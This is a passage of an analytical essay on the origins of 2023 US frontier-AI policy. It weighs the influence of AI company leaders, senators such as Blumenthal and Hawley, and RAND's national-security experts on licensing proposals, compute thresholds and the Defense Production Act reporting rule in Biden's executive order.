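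| Anthropic | A registry of large training runs and compulsory tests | NIST, for the tests |
| Google | Risk assessments for specific high-risk uses | Existing regulators, with NIST advising |
| Inflection | Audits of all models above set thresholds | A new agency |

Google was furthest from Altman's position. It opposed a "Department of AI" and argued that the regulators of health care, finance and other industries understood their fields better than a new body would. It also wanted whoever deployed a system to be responsible for assessing its risks, which would have shifted some of the burden from developers to their customers.

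Anthropic's position in June was closer to the order that Biden later signed. *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), its submission to the same US agency that GovAI researchers had written to, recommended a confidential registry of large training runs. Before training began, a developer would give its home government details of the model, the computing equipment, the expected finishing date and its safety plans. Anthropic also wanted compulsory red-teaming by outsiders before advanced systems were released. Its main recommendations did not include licensing. Two Anthropic employees had helped to write the 2022 British submission on reporting.

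Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions differed partly in wording. If the law bars a company from releasing a model until it has passed a government test, passing the test works much like getting a licence. Amodei's proposal in July was therefore close to the licensing scheme Altman had described in May, though Amodei would have put NIST in charge.

In a 2024 essay excerpted in *GPT2, five years on*, Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, wrote that policies built around severe risks tend to give a regulator a great deal of power, and that governments seldom give such power back. He favored a few ideas that would be useful in any future over a confident bet on one. His objection applies more to licensing than to a registry, because a government that only receives reports cannot block a model.

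These disagreements make it hard to credit the agenda to the industry as a whole. If company leaders supplied the licensing proposal, OpenAI and Microsoft deserve most of the credit. Anthropic has a better claim than either of them to credit for the reporting requirements.

### The charge that industry wrote rules to suit itself

Critics also say that the leaders put the agenda before governments, but think they did so because a licence would cost a rich company little and might keep a small one out. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) says in its subheading that the companies wanted "to hold back open-source competitors", who let anyone download their models. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, similarly accused Amodei of using fear to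 obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

The accusation combines a claim about who benefits from the rules with a claim about who came up with them. Established companies often benefit from rules that somebody else wrote, so evidence that they benefit does little to show that they came up with the rules. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI education group fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power. His argument concerns the effects of licensing, and would apply equally if academics had devised it.

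The companies' own proposals are some evidence against the critics. OpenAI wanted to exempt start-ups and open-source projects below a high capability threshold, and its own models would probably have been the first to exceed it. The exemption was less generous than it sounds, because open models were improving and would eventually reach any fixed threshold. Developers who let anyone download their models also cannot promise to keep them secure or withdraw them later.

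The outcome also fits poorly with the claim that the big companies promoted licensing to protect themselves. Licensing was the part of the agenda most likely to keep out competitors, but neither government adopted it, and the reporting duty fell on the largest developers. The companies may have tried to get rules that suited them, but if so, they failed to get the most important one. Google's opposition to a new agency is also hard to explain under this claim, because few companies could have afforded a licence more easily.

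### Altman's testimony in May 2025

When Altman returned to the Senate two years after the first hearing, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" and talked about chips, energy and competition with China, Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*. She found no references to AI safety in his testimony, compared with dozens in 2023. The companies' behaviour elsewhere had changed similarly. Major AI companies opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, in 2024, and OpenAI opposed a milder bill the next year, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025). Anthropic supported the milder bill.

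Altman's 2015 post, written when he had no AI company to protect, counts against the theory that he never wanted a licensing agency and asked for one because it made him look responsible. His change of position by 2025 has more ordinary explanations. OpenAI had a large sales force by then, and about half the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left by the summer of 2024. The senators had also called the 2025 hearing to discuss beating China, whereas in 2023 they had wanted to talk about safety.

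Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Altman was also talking to the White House about building tools that would let the government slow AI development if it needed to.

Altman's sincerity matters less to the question of cause than the timing of his changes in position, because an insincere request for a licensing agency could have persuaded a senator just as well as a sincere one. He asked for licensing when politicians in Washington were worried about AI, and for restraint in regulating it when they were worried about China. This suggests that he was at least partly responding to what they wanted to hear. If so, the demand for regulation in 2023 came partly from the politicians, and Altman made it specific by proposing a licensing agency.

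### Announcing an idea and devising it

The case for company leaders rests largely on their public statements, but a chief executive may announce a policy that someone else thought of. Altman had advisers, including Sastry and the people at OpenAI who co-wrote the July paper. *Governance of superintelligence* ends by thanking six people, including Jade Leung, who had previously worked at GovAI. The passage on licensing in Altman's testimony has no footnote, so we can't tell from it whether he, his staff or someone outside the company first suggested licensing.

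Even Altman's 2015 post, the best evidence that he reached the idea early, leaves room for this objection. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel reviewed Bostrom's book that year in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015) and read Bostrom as arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with the work limited to a small set of government-approved researchers. Goertzel disagreed with Bostrom and may have made him sound stricter than he was. But if the summary is fair, a reader could have found something like licensing in the book that Altman recommended. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Musk and Bill Gates recommended it too, so its ideas were circulating among the people who founded and financed technology companies.

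The leaders undoubtedly had the attention of senior policymakers. Once Altman took up a proposal that had been in a researcher's submission for months, it could reach the president and a Senate subcommittee within weeks, and they would have thought it was his.

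## The case for Congress

Several senators who questioned Altman in May 2023 had wanted a new technology regulator before ChatGPT existed. Congress had failed for years to pass laws on social media, and these senators did not want to repeat the failure with AI. On this account, Altman recommended something some of them already favoured, and the licensing plan Blumenthal and Hawley published in September came out of an older dispute with Facebook, Google and Twitter.

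### Plans for a technology regulator in 2022

In May 2022 Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, introduced a bill to create a Federal Digital Platform Commission. *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (Senator Michael Bennet's office, 2022) described a body of five commissioners with expert staff and the power to write rules, investigate companies and fine them. It would also work to assure "the fairness and safety of algorithms", and could name some platforms "systemically important" and supervise them more closely. His office did not list licensing among the commission's powers. Bennet's precedents included the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Congress created in 1906 after a meatpacking scandal.

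At a hearing on Twitter's security failings on 13 September 2022, Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, said he was working with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren on a regulator that would license social media companies and could revoke the licences (Curi, 2022, *Twitter Security Failings Spotlight Bills Stuck in 'Purgatory'*). At the same hearing, Blumenthal said "Clearly what we're doing right now is not working" and wondered aloud whether Congress should set up a new agency.

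Graham named Hawley as another partner in the plan, according to The Washington Times (2022), and compared the licences to those that estate agents need. So both senators who wrote the 2023 framework had some connection to the idea of a technology regulator eight months before Altman testified. But Hawley's connection rests on Graham's word, and Hawley did not immediately return a call about it, according to Dunya News (*U.S. Senator thinks Twitter and Facebook may need a license to operate*).

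PoliticusUSA (2022) reported that on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Graham said on Fox News that he would unveil a "digital regulatory commission" with Warren. He was still talking about social media, and nothing in the plan concerned the capabilities of AI models. A company might lose its licence for censoring too much or for failing to stop crime and foreign interference.

### What the senators wanted on 16 May 2023

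Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing a short statement that ChatGPT had written and another program had read in an imitation of his voice. Speaking for himself, he said that Congress had faced a similar choice over social media and had "failed to seize that moment" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

Before any witness had spoken, he then said that AI companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and let independent researchers examine them. He also wanted the law to restrict or ban some uses and make companies liable for harm. He did not mention licences or a new agency.

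Blumenthal mostly used "testing" to mean checking whether a product was reliable. He suggested scorecards and "nutrition labels" for AI models, and cited NIST's test of the accuracy of facial recognition software as an example. Dangerous-capability evaluations instead check whether a model has harmful abilities, so a model that gave accurate instructions for making a weapon would fail one.

In his opening remarks, Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said nobody in the room knew. He offered no proposal. His later questions were about elections, personal data and how companies compete for people's attention, all of which he had pursued with social media companies. Other senators also compared AI to social media. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he did not want to repeat the mistake of giving a new industry "breathing space".

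One of Blumenthal's questions suggests that he did not share the Oxford researchers' concerns. He quoted Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then said Altman may have been thinking of job losses, which were Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Someone whom FHI or GovAI had briefed at any length would probably not have read the warning that way.

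Graham brought up licensing during his questioning. He said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and he recommended an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI. Altman had already suggested licensing in his opening statement, but Graham was applying his own plan from the previous September to a new industry.

Graham may even have influenced Altman. Altman's opening statement mentioned licences but no new American agency. He did not recommend an agency with the power to revoke licences until Graham had questioned him. He had wanted a new agency in 2015, so that idea was not new to him, but Graham had just asked him about the power to revoke a licence.

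The opening statements are weaker evidence of independence than they look, because some senators had already met the witnesses. Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for meeting senators "privately in helping to guide what we're going to do", and Cory Booker mentioned an earlier conversation with Altman. The September 2022 remarks are better evidence, because nobody was lobbying the Senate about ChatGPT at that time.

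The senators did not arrive with a common plan either. Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. Hawley objected that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress should not "just let people sue you". Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles" around any new agency that lacked money and scientists. Peter Welch, who had introduced Bennet's bill in the House of Representatives, firmly supported an agency and said that Congress could not keep up with the technology by itself.

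### Marcus's comparison with drug regulation

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, proposed a safety review like the FDA's before a company released an AI system widely. The senators could support this without accepting any theory of superhuman machines. According to Hendrix, Marcus told them that before a company gave a product to a hundred million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it".

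Under Marcus's plan, a company seeking a licence would have to make a safety case explaining why its product's benefits outweighed its harms. Qualified outside scientists would judge whether the company had dealt with the risks. After release, an agency would monitor the product for problems and could recall it. Marcus also wanted public money for research on making AI trustworthy.

Marcus's review depended on how many people would use a system. He thought a company might release a product to a million or even ten million people without review, because problems would show up while the damage was still limited. GovAI's researchers looked at how much computation went into a model. The two rules would often cover the same products, but Marcus's would not cover a powerful model that a company used only internally.

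Marcus told the senators that he had turned to policy in February 2023, after Microsoft kept its Bing chatbot on the market even though the chatbot had urged a journalist to get a divorce. This account of his motives is plausible and does not involve Oxford. But that spring he had also joined people who worried about advanced AI in signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, though he told Hawley that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally".

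The FDA was also an obvious comparison. Bennet had used it a year before, and Anderljung and colleagues mentioned drug manufacturing in July. Since people with quite different concerns repeatedly drew on the same agency, a reference to drug licensing is poor evidence that one of them had read another. Marcus's testimony supports the view that the idea of pre-release review arose separately, but he was an outside expert, so it does not show that the idea came from Congress.

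### The Blumenthal and Hawley framework

Three weeks after the hearing, Hawley was circulating five principles for AI legislation. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), one would require a licence to create a generative AI model, meaning a model that produces text, images or other material. The others dealt with lawsuits, personal data, children and China. The hearing is the most likely reason he changed his mind about licensing, or at least added it to lawsuits. But the summary of his principles gave no threshold for which models would need a licence. Altman wanted to exempt less capable models, and GovAI's researchers wanted any licensing limited to the riskiest. If Hawley took the idea from either of them, he dropped the limit they considered essential.

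He and Blumenthal published their joint framework, which is about a page long, in September. The first of its five clauses contains the licensing regime (AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants.

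The senators went further than Altman or Anderljung and colleagues by using GPT-4, a model already on sale, as their example. Altman had told Hirono that licensing was for future systems, not for what models could already do, and Anderljung and colleagues had doubted that the models of 2023 justified the burden.

Three of the other clauses also bear on advanced models:

- On legal accountability, the oversight body and private citizens could take AI companies to court. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI.
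- On national security, the government would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and the hardware for them from China, Russia and other adversaries.
- On transparency, developers would disclose information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety. Independent researchers would get the data they needed to evaluate models, and the oversight body would keep a public database that included serious incidents.

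The last clause, on consumers and children, mainly concerns the companies that put AI to use.

Some details closely match what the two senators had said. The oversight body would report on AI's effects on employment, which Blumenthal had said he feared. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, which addresses Hawley's complaint about agencies. State attorneys general might share the power to enforce the law, and at a hearing on 12 September Blumenthal said that he and Hawley, both former attorneys general, had "a deep and abiding affection" for those powers (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office). A think tank's draft might have included any one of these details, but all three together suggest that the senators or their regular staff shaped the text.

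### What Congress had proposed before and what it had not

The framework's main elements have forerunners in Congress, but several parts of the wider 2023 agenda do not appear in it at all.

| Element | Forerunner in Congress | In the September framework? |
|---|---|---|
| New regulator | Bennet's bill, May 2022 | Yes |
| Licences | Graham's plan for social media, September 2022 | Yes |
| Testing before release | Blumenthal's call for testing, May 2023 | Yes |
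| Researchers' access to data | Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar's social media bill, by September 2022 | Yes |
| Testing bodies | Blumenthal's question about independent laboratories, May 2023 | No, though the regulator could audit |
| Tests for help with weapons | None before Altman suggested it on 16 May | No |
| Compute thresholds | None before Altman suggested them on 16 May | No |

When Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked Altman what an AI law should cover, Altman said that a threshold of computing power would be the easiest rule to write, but that he would prefer one based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents. No senator had raised either idea before he did. This is what one would expect if legislators supplied the familiar tools of regulation and outside experts supplied the ones specific to AI.

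Hawley and Blumenthal adopted capability testing in a later bill. MacKenzie reports in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that they proposed having developers submit advanced systems for tests of weaponisation and loss of control before deployment. Experts had been recommending such tests since at least spring 2023.

The idea of licensing AI models is harder to attribute. By 2022 Congress was considering a regulator and revocable licences, but for companies that carried other people's posts. Extending the idea to AI developers was a small change, and Altman, Marcus and Graham all made it on the same morning. Blumenthal's office gave the witnesses some of the credit. Its *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023) noted that the framework followed hearings with Altman and Amodei, and quoted Blumenthal as saying that executives and experts would "help us shape legislation".

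### Schumer's initiative and the autumn forums

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, began an AI initiative in April 2023, a month before Altman testified. By June he had formed a working group with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The initiative is evidence that the Senate's leaders were already interested, but it contributed little to the content of the 2023 agenda. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reports that the group left most of the drafting to Senate committees.

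The group's main activity that autumn was a series of AI Insight Forums. The first, a closed-door meeting of senators, technology executives and researchers, took place after Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework, so it cannot have been the source of their plan.

Bennet used the occasion to promote his commission. He and Welch had reintroduced the bill two days after the May hearing, and the new version explicitly covered AI-generated content and required some platforms to audit their algorithms and publish risk assessments, according to Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023). On 19 September Bennet (2023) wrote to Schumer that a new federal agency was now needed. Graham and Warren had made their own proposal in July, and after the forums all four senators urged Schumer to create a regulator. "Piecemeal efforts to regulate technology have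 failed," they wrote in a letter quoted in The Hill, and they blamed social media platforms for harming children and undermining privacy.

The senators' argument had hardly changed since 2022, so they probably did not get it from AI researchers. But Congress passed none of these bills, and the reporting rule came from the White House, which did not need the senators' votes. The case for Congress is therefore mostly about licensing.

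### The reply from Blumenthal's office

In October 2023, Politico asked Blumenthal's office about a policy fellow there who had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, but said that Blumenthal "makes his own, independent decisions on policy" and puts consumers' interests ahead of the industry's.

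The reply plausibly describes who made the final decisions. Blumenthal was considering a new regulator in 2022, and he chose to cover GPT-4 even though the best-known advocate of licensing wanted to start with later models. But a senator can choose independently among options that others have prepared. His staff also had other sources for such options, since a RAND researcher said in April that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff.

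The reply is very weak evidence about who drafted the plan, because an office would probably say the same thing whether the fellow had written the licensing clause or had never seen it. The refusal to describe the fellow's work is no more informative, because an office might keep such matters private in either case. Dated drafts of the framework from the summer of 2023, naming the people who worked on them, would be far better evidence.

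## The case for national-security experts

Congress passed no law on frontier models in 2023, so the agenda's only legal duty on companies, a reporting rule, came from the White House. Biden based the rule on a national defence statute, and the dangers named in his order were weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Jason Matheny, a former White House security official who ran the RAND Corporation, had asked senators for a similar rule six months earlier, citing the same statute. RAND staff then helped draft the order. On the reporting rule, the case for the national-security experts is stronger than the case for the Oxford researchers, the company leaders or Congress.

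### The AI commission and the chip export controls

American security officials took an interest in AI well before ChatGPT. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and in 2021 its members warned that China would overtake the United States within a decade if trends continued. This account comes from Senate testimony that Shift5, a defence technology company, published after ChatGPT came out. The senators had asked the witness what progress the government had made on the commission's recommendations, so they still remembered its work.

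The warning was about a rival country, whereas the 2023 agenda was more about models that might help almost anyone make a weapon. The clearest link between the two is Matheny, who had been one of the commissioners.

The export controls of October 2022 are a closer precedent. A month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* quotes one stated aim, to "limit the PRC's ability to obtain advanced computing chips". Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had hired into the White House, was one of the policy's main architects, according to a Semafor report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

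By late 2022 the government was already restricting access to computing hardware to slow AI development abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had the staff to do this, and it also runs most of the government's surveys of companies under the Defense Production Act. A rule about large domestic training runs was a fairly short step for people who already tracked chip exports.

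The controls, however, applied only to exports, so American developers could still train whatever they liked. They also did little about open models, because the export rules generally exempt software that its owner has made public. And GovAI's researchers had written to the British government about training compute in August 2022, two months before the controls, so they did not get the idea from them.

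### Matheny's requests to Congress

Matheny testified to Congress at least three times in the first half of 2023, and his proposals became more specific each time. *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny 2023), his testimony to a Senate committee on 8 March, contains eight recommendations. He suggested that officials consider a regulatory framework for AI, treat AI hardware as critical infrastructure, and consider tracking where that hardware went and how people used it. He gave no thresholds and did not mention training runs.

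Six weeks later, on 19 April, Matheny told a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity that he lost sleep over the use of AI to develop cyber and biological weapons against which there was no reliable defence. He thought a model used this way would most likely have been stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

Matheny's written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, and gave an example threshold for each. He also wanted strong export controls on chips, and wanted cloud companies with defence contracts to check their customers' identities. For the longer term, he suggested research on controls built into chips to stop anyone from developing a large model without security safeguards.

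The idea of a reporting duty predated Matheny's recommendation. Whittlestone and colleagues had proposed one to the British government in 2022, and Altman had written in February 2023 that governments should have insight into large training runs. But Matheny's recommendation combined a unit, a threshold, a list of things to report and a statute, and he made it almost a month before Altman testified to the Senate.

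*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), which he presented to the House science committee on 22 June, argued more from the interests of industry. It warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI after a major accident, much as accidents had set back nuclear power. It repeated the reporting proposal with a new threshold for training runs but did not name the Act. It also recommended risk assessments before training, red-team tests before deployment, and enough money for NIST to continue its work on AI risk.

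His colleague Jeff Alstott, an information scientist who had worked with him in the White House, testified to another Senate subcommittee on 19 September. The main figures in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023) and Matheny's testimony compare with the October order as follows:

| | Matheny, 19 April | Matheny, 22 June | Alstott, 19 September | Order, 30 October |
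|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 10^27 "bit operations" | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data |
| Computing cluster | 1,000 AI chips | 1,000 AI chips | 10,000 advanced chips | 10^20 operations per second |
| Size of model | 100 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters | None given | At least tens of billions, as part of a definition |
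| Duty on the largest training runs | Report | Report | Security and independent assessment | Report |
| Legal power | Defense Production Act | None named | None named | Defense Production Act |

The order is closest to Matheny's two proposals. Alstott, by contrast, attached the 10^26 threshold to heavier duties and did not mention a simple report on each training run.

The differences show that somebody else also worked on the details. None of the three testimonies contains the lower threshold for biological data, and the order measured clusters by speed rather than by number of chips. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do very roughly 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic then common in training. Ten thousand of them would reach about 10^19, a tenth of the order's threshold. The drafters therefore exempted many clusters that Alstott would have covered, and still more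 that Matheny would have covered.

### The use of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to help the government get what it needed from industry, and has since widened the meaning of "national defence" several times. The order does not name the provision it relies on for the reporting rule, but the Institute for Law & AI identifies it as section 705, which lets the president obtain information from companies by regulation, subpoena or other means.

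Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 that collecting such information in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". But under Biden's order, companies had to keep reporting indefinitely. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that Biden had stretched the Act beyond its text and history, since Congress had meant it for producing and stockpiling goods.

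Using the Defense Production Act to get information from AI companies was unusual, which makes it useful evidence of Matheny's influence. Many people wanted the companies to tell the government more, but fewer would have thought of using a wartime production law, and Matheny had recommended that approach to the Senate.

The evidence is still not conclusive, because White House lawyers who had never heard of Matheny's testimony could have found section 705 within a few days. A president who did not want to wait for Congress had few other ways to compel reports, and the lawyers already knew the Act. The government had used it for masks, ventilators and vaccines during the pandemic, and in March 2023 Biden invoked another part of it to support the manufacture of circuit boards. The Institute for Law & AI later ranked the existing powers that might apply to frontier models and put this Act first.

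### The licensing proposal of April 2023

On the day Matheny testified to the cybersecurity subcommittee, Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups set up by the founder of eBay. He wrote that he had already shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties", according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday confirmed the contents of the email and said Alstott had wanted the proposal kept private because it was not final.

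Altman recommended licensing to the Senate on 16 May, 27 days later. Dozens of congressional staff therefore had access to a detailed plan for licensing AI models before he, Marcus or Graham discussed one in public. This weakens any claim that Altman introduced Congress to the idea.

An unsigned and undated document, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, may be a version of Alstott's proposal. It contains the words "constrain the proliferation", which Politico quoted from his plan. It also gives the same three thresholds as Matheny's April testimony and uses the same odd unit, "bit operations". It links to a scientific paper from April 2023. But nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote it.

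Whoever did write it wanted the government to intervene at three points:

- Anyone gathering more than about 1,000 AI chips would need a licence, and would have to protect the chips and report large training runs on them.
- A developer would need a licence to start a training run just beyond the largest of the day. It would have to use methods that made the model less likely to help design weapons or to escape as a computer worm.
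- After training, independent evaluators would check the model before the developer got a licence to release it. The requirements would be lighter for a company that only let people use a model online than for one that let them download it.

The stages depend on each other. Uploading a file anonymously is so easy that a rule about releasing models would be nearly impossible to enforce unless officials knew who was training them. They could learn that only by knowing who had the chips. The document compares this approach to the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, which is imperfect but still useful. The lighter treatment of online access resembles the "structured access" that Shevlane had described at GovAI a year earlier.

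The document also acknowledges the limits of existing law. It says the president could use section 705 to track chips and perhaps training runs, which it calls "a novel, though credible, use" of the power. For licences, it recommends that the government use three methods together: making compliance a condition of federal contracts and grants, stretching the laws on exports and nuclear secrets, and creating new legal powers. It says that only the first method could already cover chips, training and release together, and that this would probably take at least two years. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act much as the document had suggested, to require reports but not licences.

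The licensing plan that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September shows less sign of the proposal. It left out the proposal's most distinctive features, a compute threshold and the tracking of chips. Its example of a model that needed a licence was GPT-4, whereas the unsigned document set its threshold beyond GPT-4. It is also not known whether any of the 40 staff worked for Blumenthal, Hawley or Graham.

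Open Philanthropy, which funded RAND's research on AI, published measures similar to Alstott's, including tracking clusters of chips and requiring a licence to develop frontier models. Politico described both Alstott and Matheny as prominent effective altruists, members of a movement that began largely in Oxford and tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, so they may count as Oxford-linked under the widest definition. Both had also worked in the intelligence community, and their worries about theft, weapons and rival states are common in that profession. Their proposals are therefore good evidence for the security experts' role, though they do little to show that those experts reached their ideas independently of the Oxford network.

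### RAND's part in drafting the order

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers were "a driving force" behind the order's reporting requirements, in a passage reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023). Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 that Politico had found that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Alstott's title was senior information scientist when he testified.

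RAND acknowledged taking part. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that the White House would probably issue an important executive action the following week, and that RAND's work had contributed to it and to new export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. After Politico's story, Hiday acknowledged that RAND personnel had a role in drafting the order, according to CryptoRank's *RAND's role in shaping Biden's AI policy*. He said that sharing expertise with policymakers was part of RAND's mission. Cruz's letter cites a RAND spokesperson who described the role more narrowly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

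Both sides thus agree that RAND's staff contributed to the order before Biden signed it, and RAND has said that they were involved in the drafting. The evidence for the other candidates is less direct. GovAI's researchers, for example, sent the White House a submission, but it is unclear whether officials used it.

It is much less clear how much RAND decided. RAND deserves more of the credit if it first proposed requiring reports than if White House officials had already chosen to require them and wanted only technical help with the wording. An unnamed AI researcher told Politico, in a passage quoted by Liberty Nation, that RAND had acted as "the initial recommender for key provisions" and had not simply helped the administration carry out its own priorities. That is one person's opinion, and the White House has not published the drafts that could confirm it.

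RAND was also a large organisation, and some of its AI specialists had nothing to do with the order. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre and co-wrote a report on protecting model weights from theft, told VentureBeat that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or known about it. He pointed out that the companies had already promised to protect their weights in the July pledges, months before his report. So at least one part of section 4 had an obvious source outside RAND.

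### Cruz's comparison with Alstott's testimony

Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's September testimony. The order itself gives only partial support for this:

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them | Owners report them. Checks apply only to foreign customers of cloud companies, under rules still to come |
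| Developers protect powerful models from theft | Developers report their security measures, but the order sets no standard |
| Outsiders assess frontier models, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests, and nobody can hold a model back |
| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No general equivalent |
| Gene synthesis companies check their customers' identity | A new screening framework, which federally funded researchers' suppliers must follow |
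| Sellers screen synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | Part of the same framework |

The order covers the subjects of five of the recommendations, but usually goes less far than Alstott wanted. It falls furthest short of the third, an independent assessment that Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, under which the government can refuse permission. This amounted to licensing, and Biden did not adopt it. The last two recommendations have little to do with the frontier agenda, since they apply to companies that make DNA, and the government already had guidance on screening DNA orders.

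Even a perfect match between Alstott's testimony and the order would prove little. He testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials were already preparing it. If RAND's staff were supplying drafts by then, he may have been describing provisions to senators that he had already seen or suggested. He also noted that his testimony built on Matheny's from June, so the order and the testimony could be similar because both drew on Matheny.

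We would expect the order and the testimony to resemble each other whether the order followed the testimony or the testimony followed a draft of the order, so the resemblance does little to show which happened. Matheny's April testimony is much better evidence because he gave it more than six months before the order came out. It would be somewhat weaker evidence if White House staff were already planning a reporting rule in April and had told him so, but nothing public suggests that they were.

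### Who chose 10^26

There appears to be no public record of who chose the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* traces proposals for the figure but does not name anyone who selected it for the White House.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites Alstott's September testimony for the 10^26 figure, but Matheny had used it in his testimony on 22 June, the earliest public use found so far. Two weeks later, Anderljung and colleagues published "Frontier AI Regulation", which gave the same number as one possible way to define a dangerous model. Matheny used it as the order later did, as the threshold above which a company must report a training run.

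The two-week gap is too short to show that the number passed from RAND to Oxford. A workshop had already been held on a draft of the July paper, so Matheny or his staff could have seen the figure there first. By September, The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, had also proposed 10^26, as a level above which governments would prohibit development. These groups may have chosen the number only because it was the obvious round one.

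Matheny's April figure was 10^27 "bit operations", a unit that his testimony does not explain. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reads this as ten times the later threshold. Another natural reading is the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Assuming 16-bit values, which developers commonly used to train large models, 10^27 bit operations is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary ones, or three times the compute used for GPT-4. The nearest power of ten is 10^26. If that reading is correct, Matheny changed the unit between April and June but barely changed the threshold, and he had proposed something close to the order's figure eleven weeks before the July paper appeared.

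## What citations and shared wording show

Shared wording can be better evidence of influence than shared figures, because groups working independently are much less likely to write the same sentence than to choose the same round number, such as 10^26. A citation would be better still, but the government texts of 2023 seldom cite anything that shows where their policies came from.

### Why policy texts make poor citation trails

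Academics cite work partly to show where an idea came from, while government lawyers cite statutes to show that the president or a minister has the power to act. In Executive Order 14110, the White House also listed earlier steps it meant to build on, but these were the government's own, such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. The order does not mention RAND, whose staff helped to draft it, so the absence of GovAI's name is weak evidence that GovAI had no influence.

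Bills in Congress are no more helpful. They consist largely of changes to existing law, so they refer to other statutes and rarely to research.

Witnesses use footnotes mostly to back up facts. Altman's written testimony to the Senate has 50 numbered notes, and 42 of them cite pages from OpenAI or its investment fund. Three cite research papers that OpenAI staff wrote or co-wrote, and the other five cite a Microsoft announcement and four items from news organisations. The notes support facts such as the trial of GPT-4 as a tutor by Khan Academy, an educational charity. The last note is in a passage about jobs, just before Altman turns to what governments should do, so none of his three recommendations has a source.

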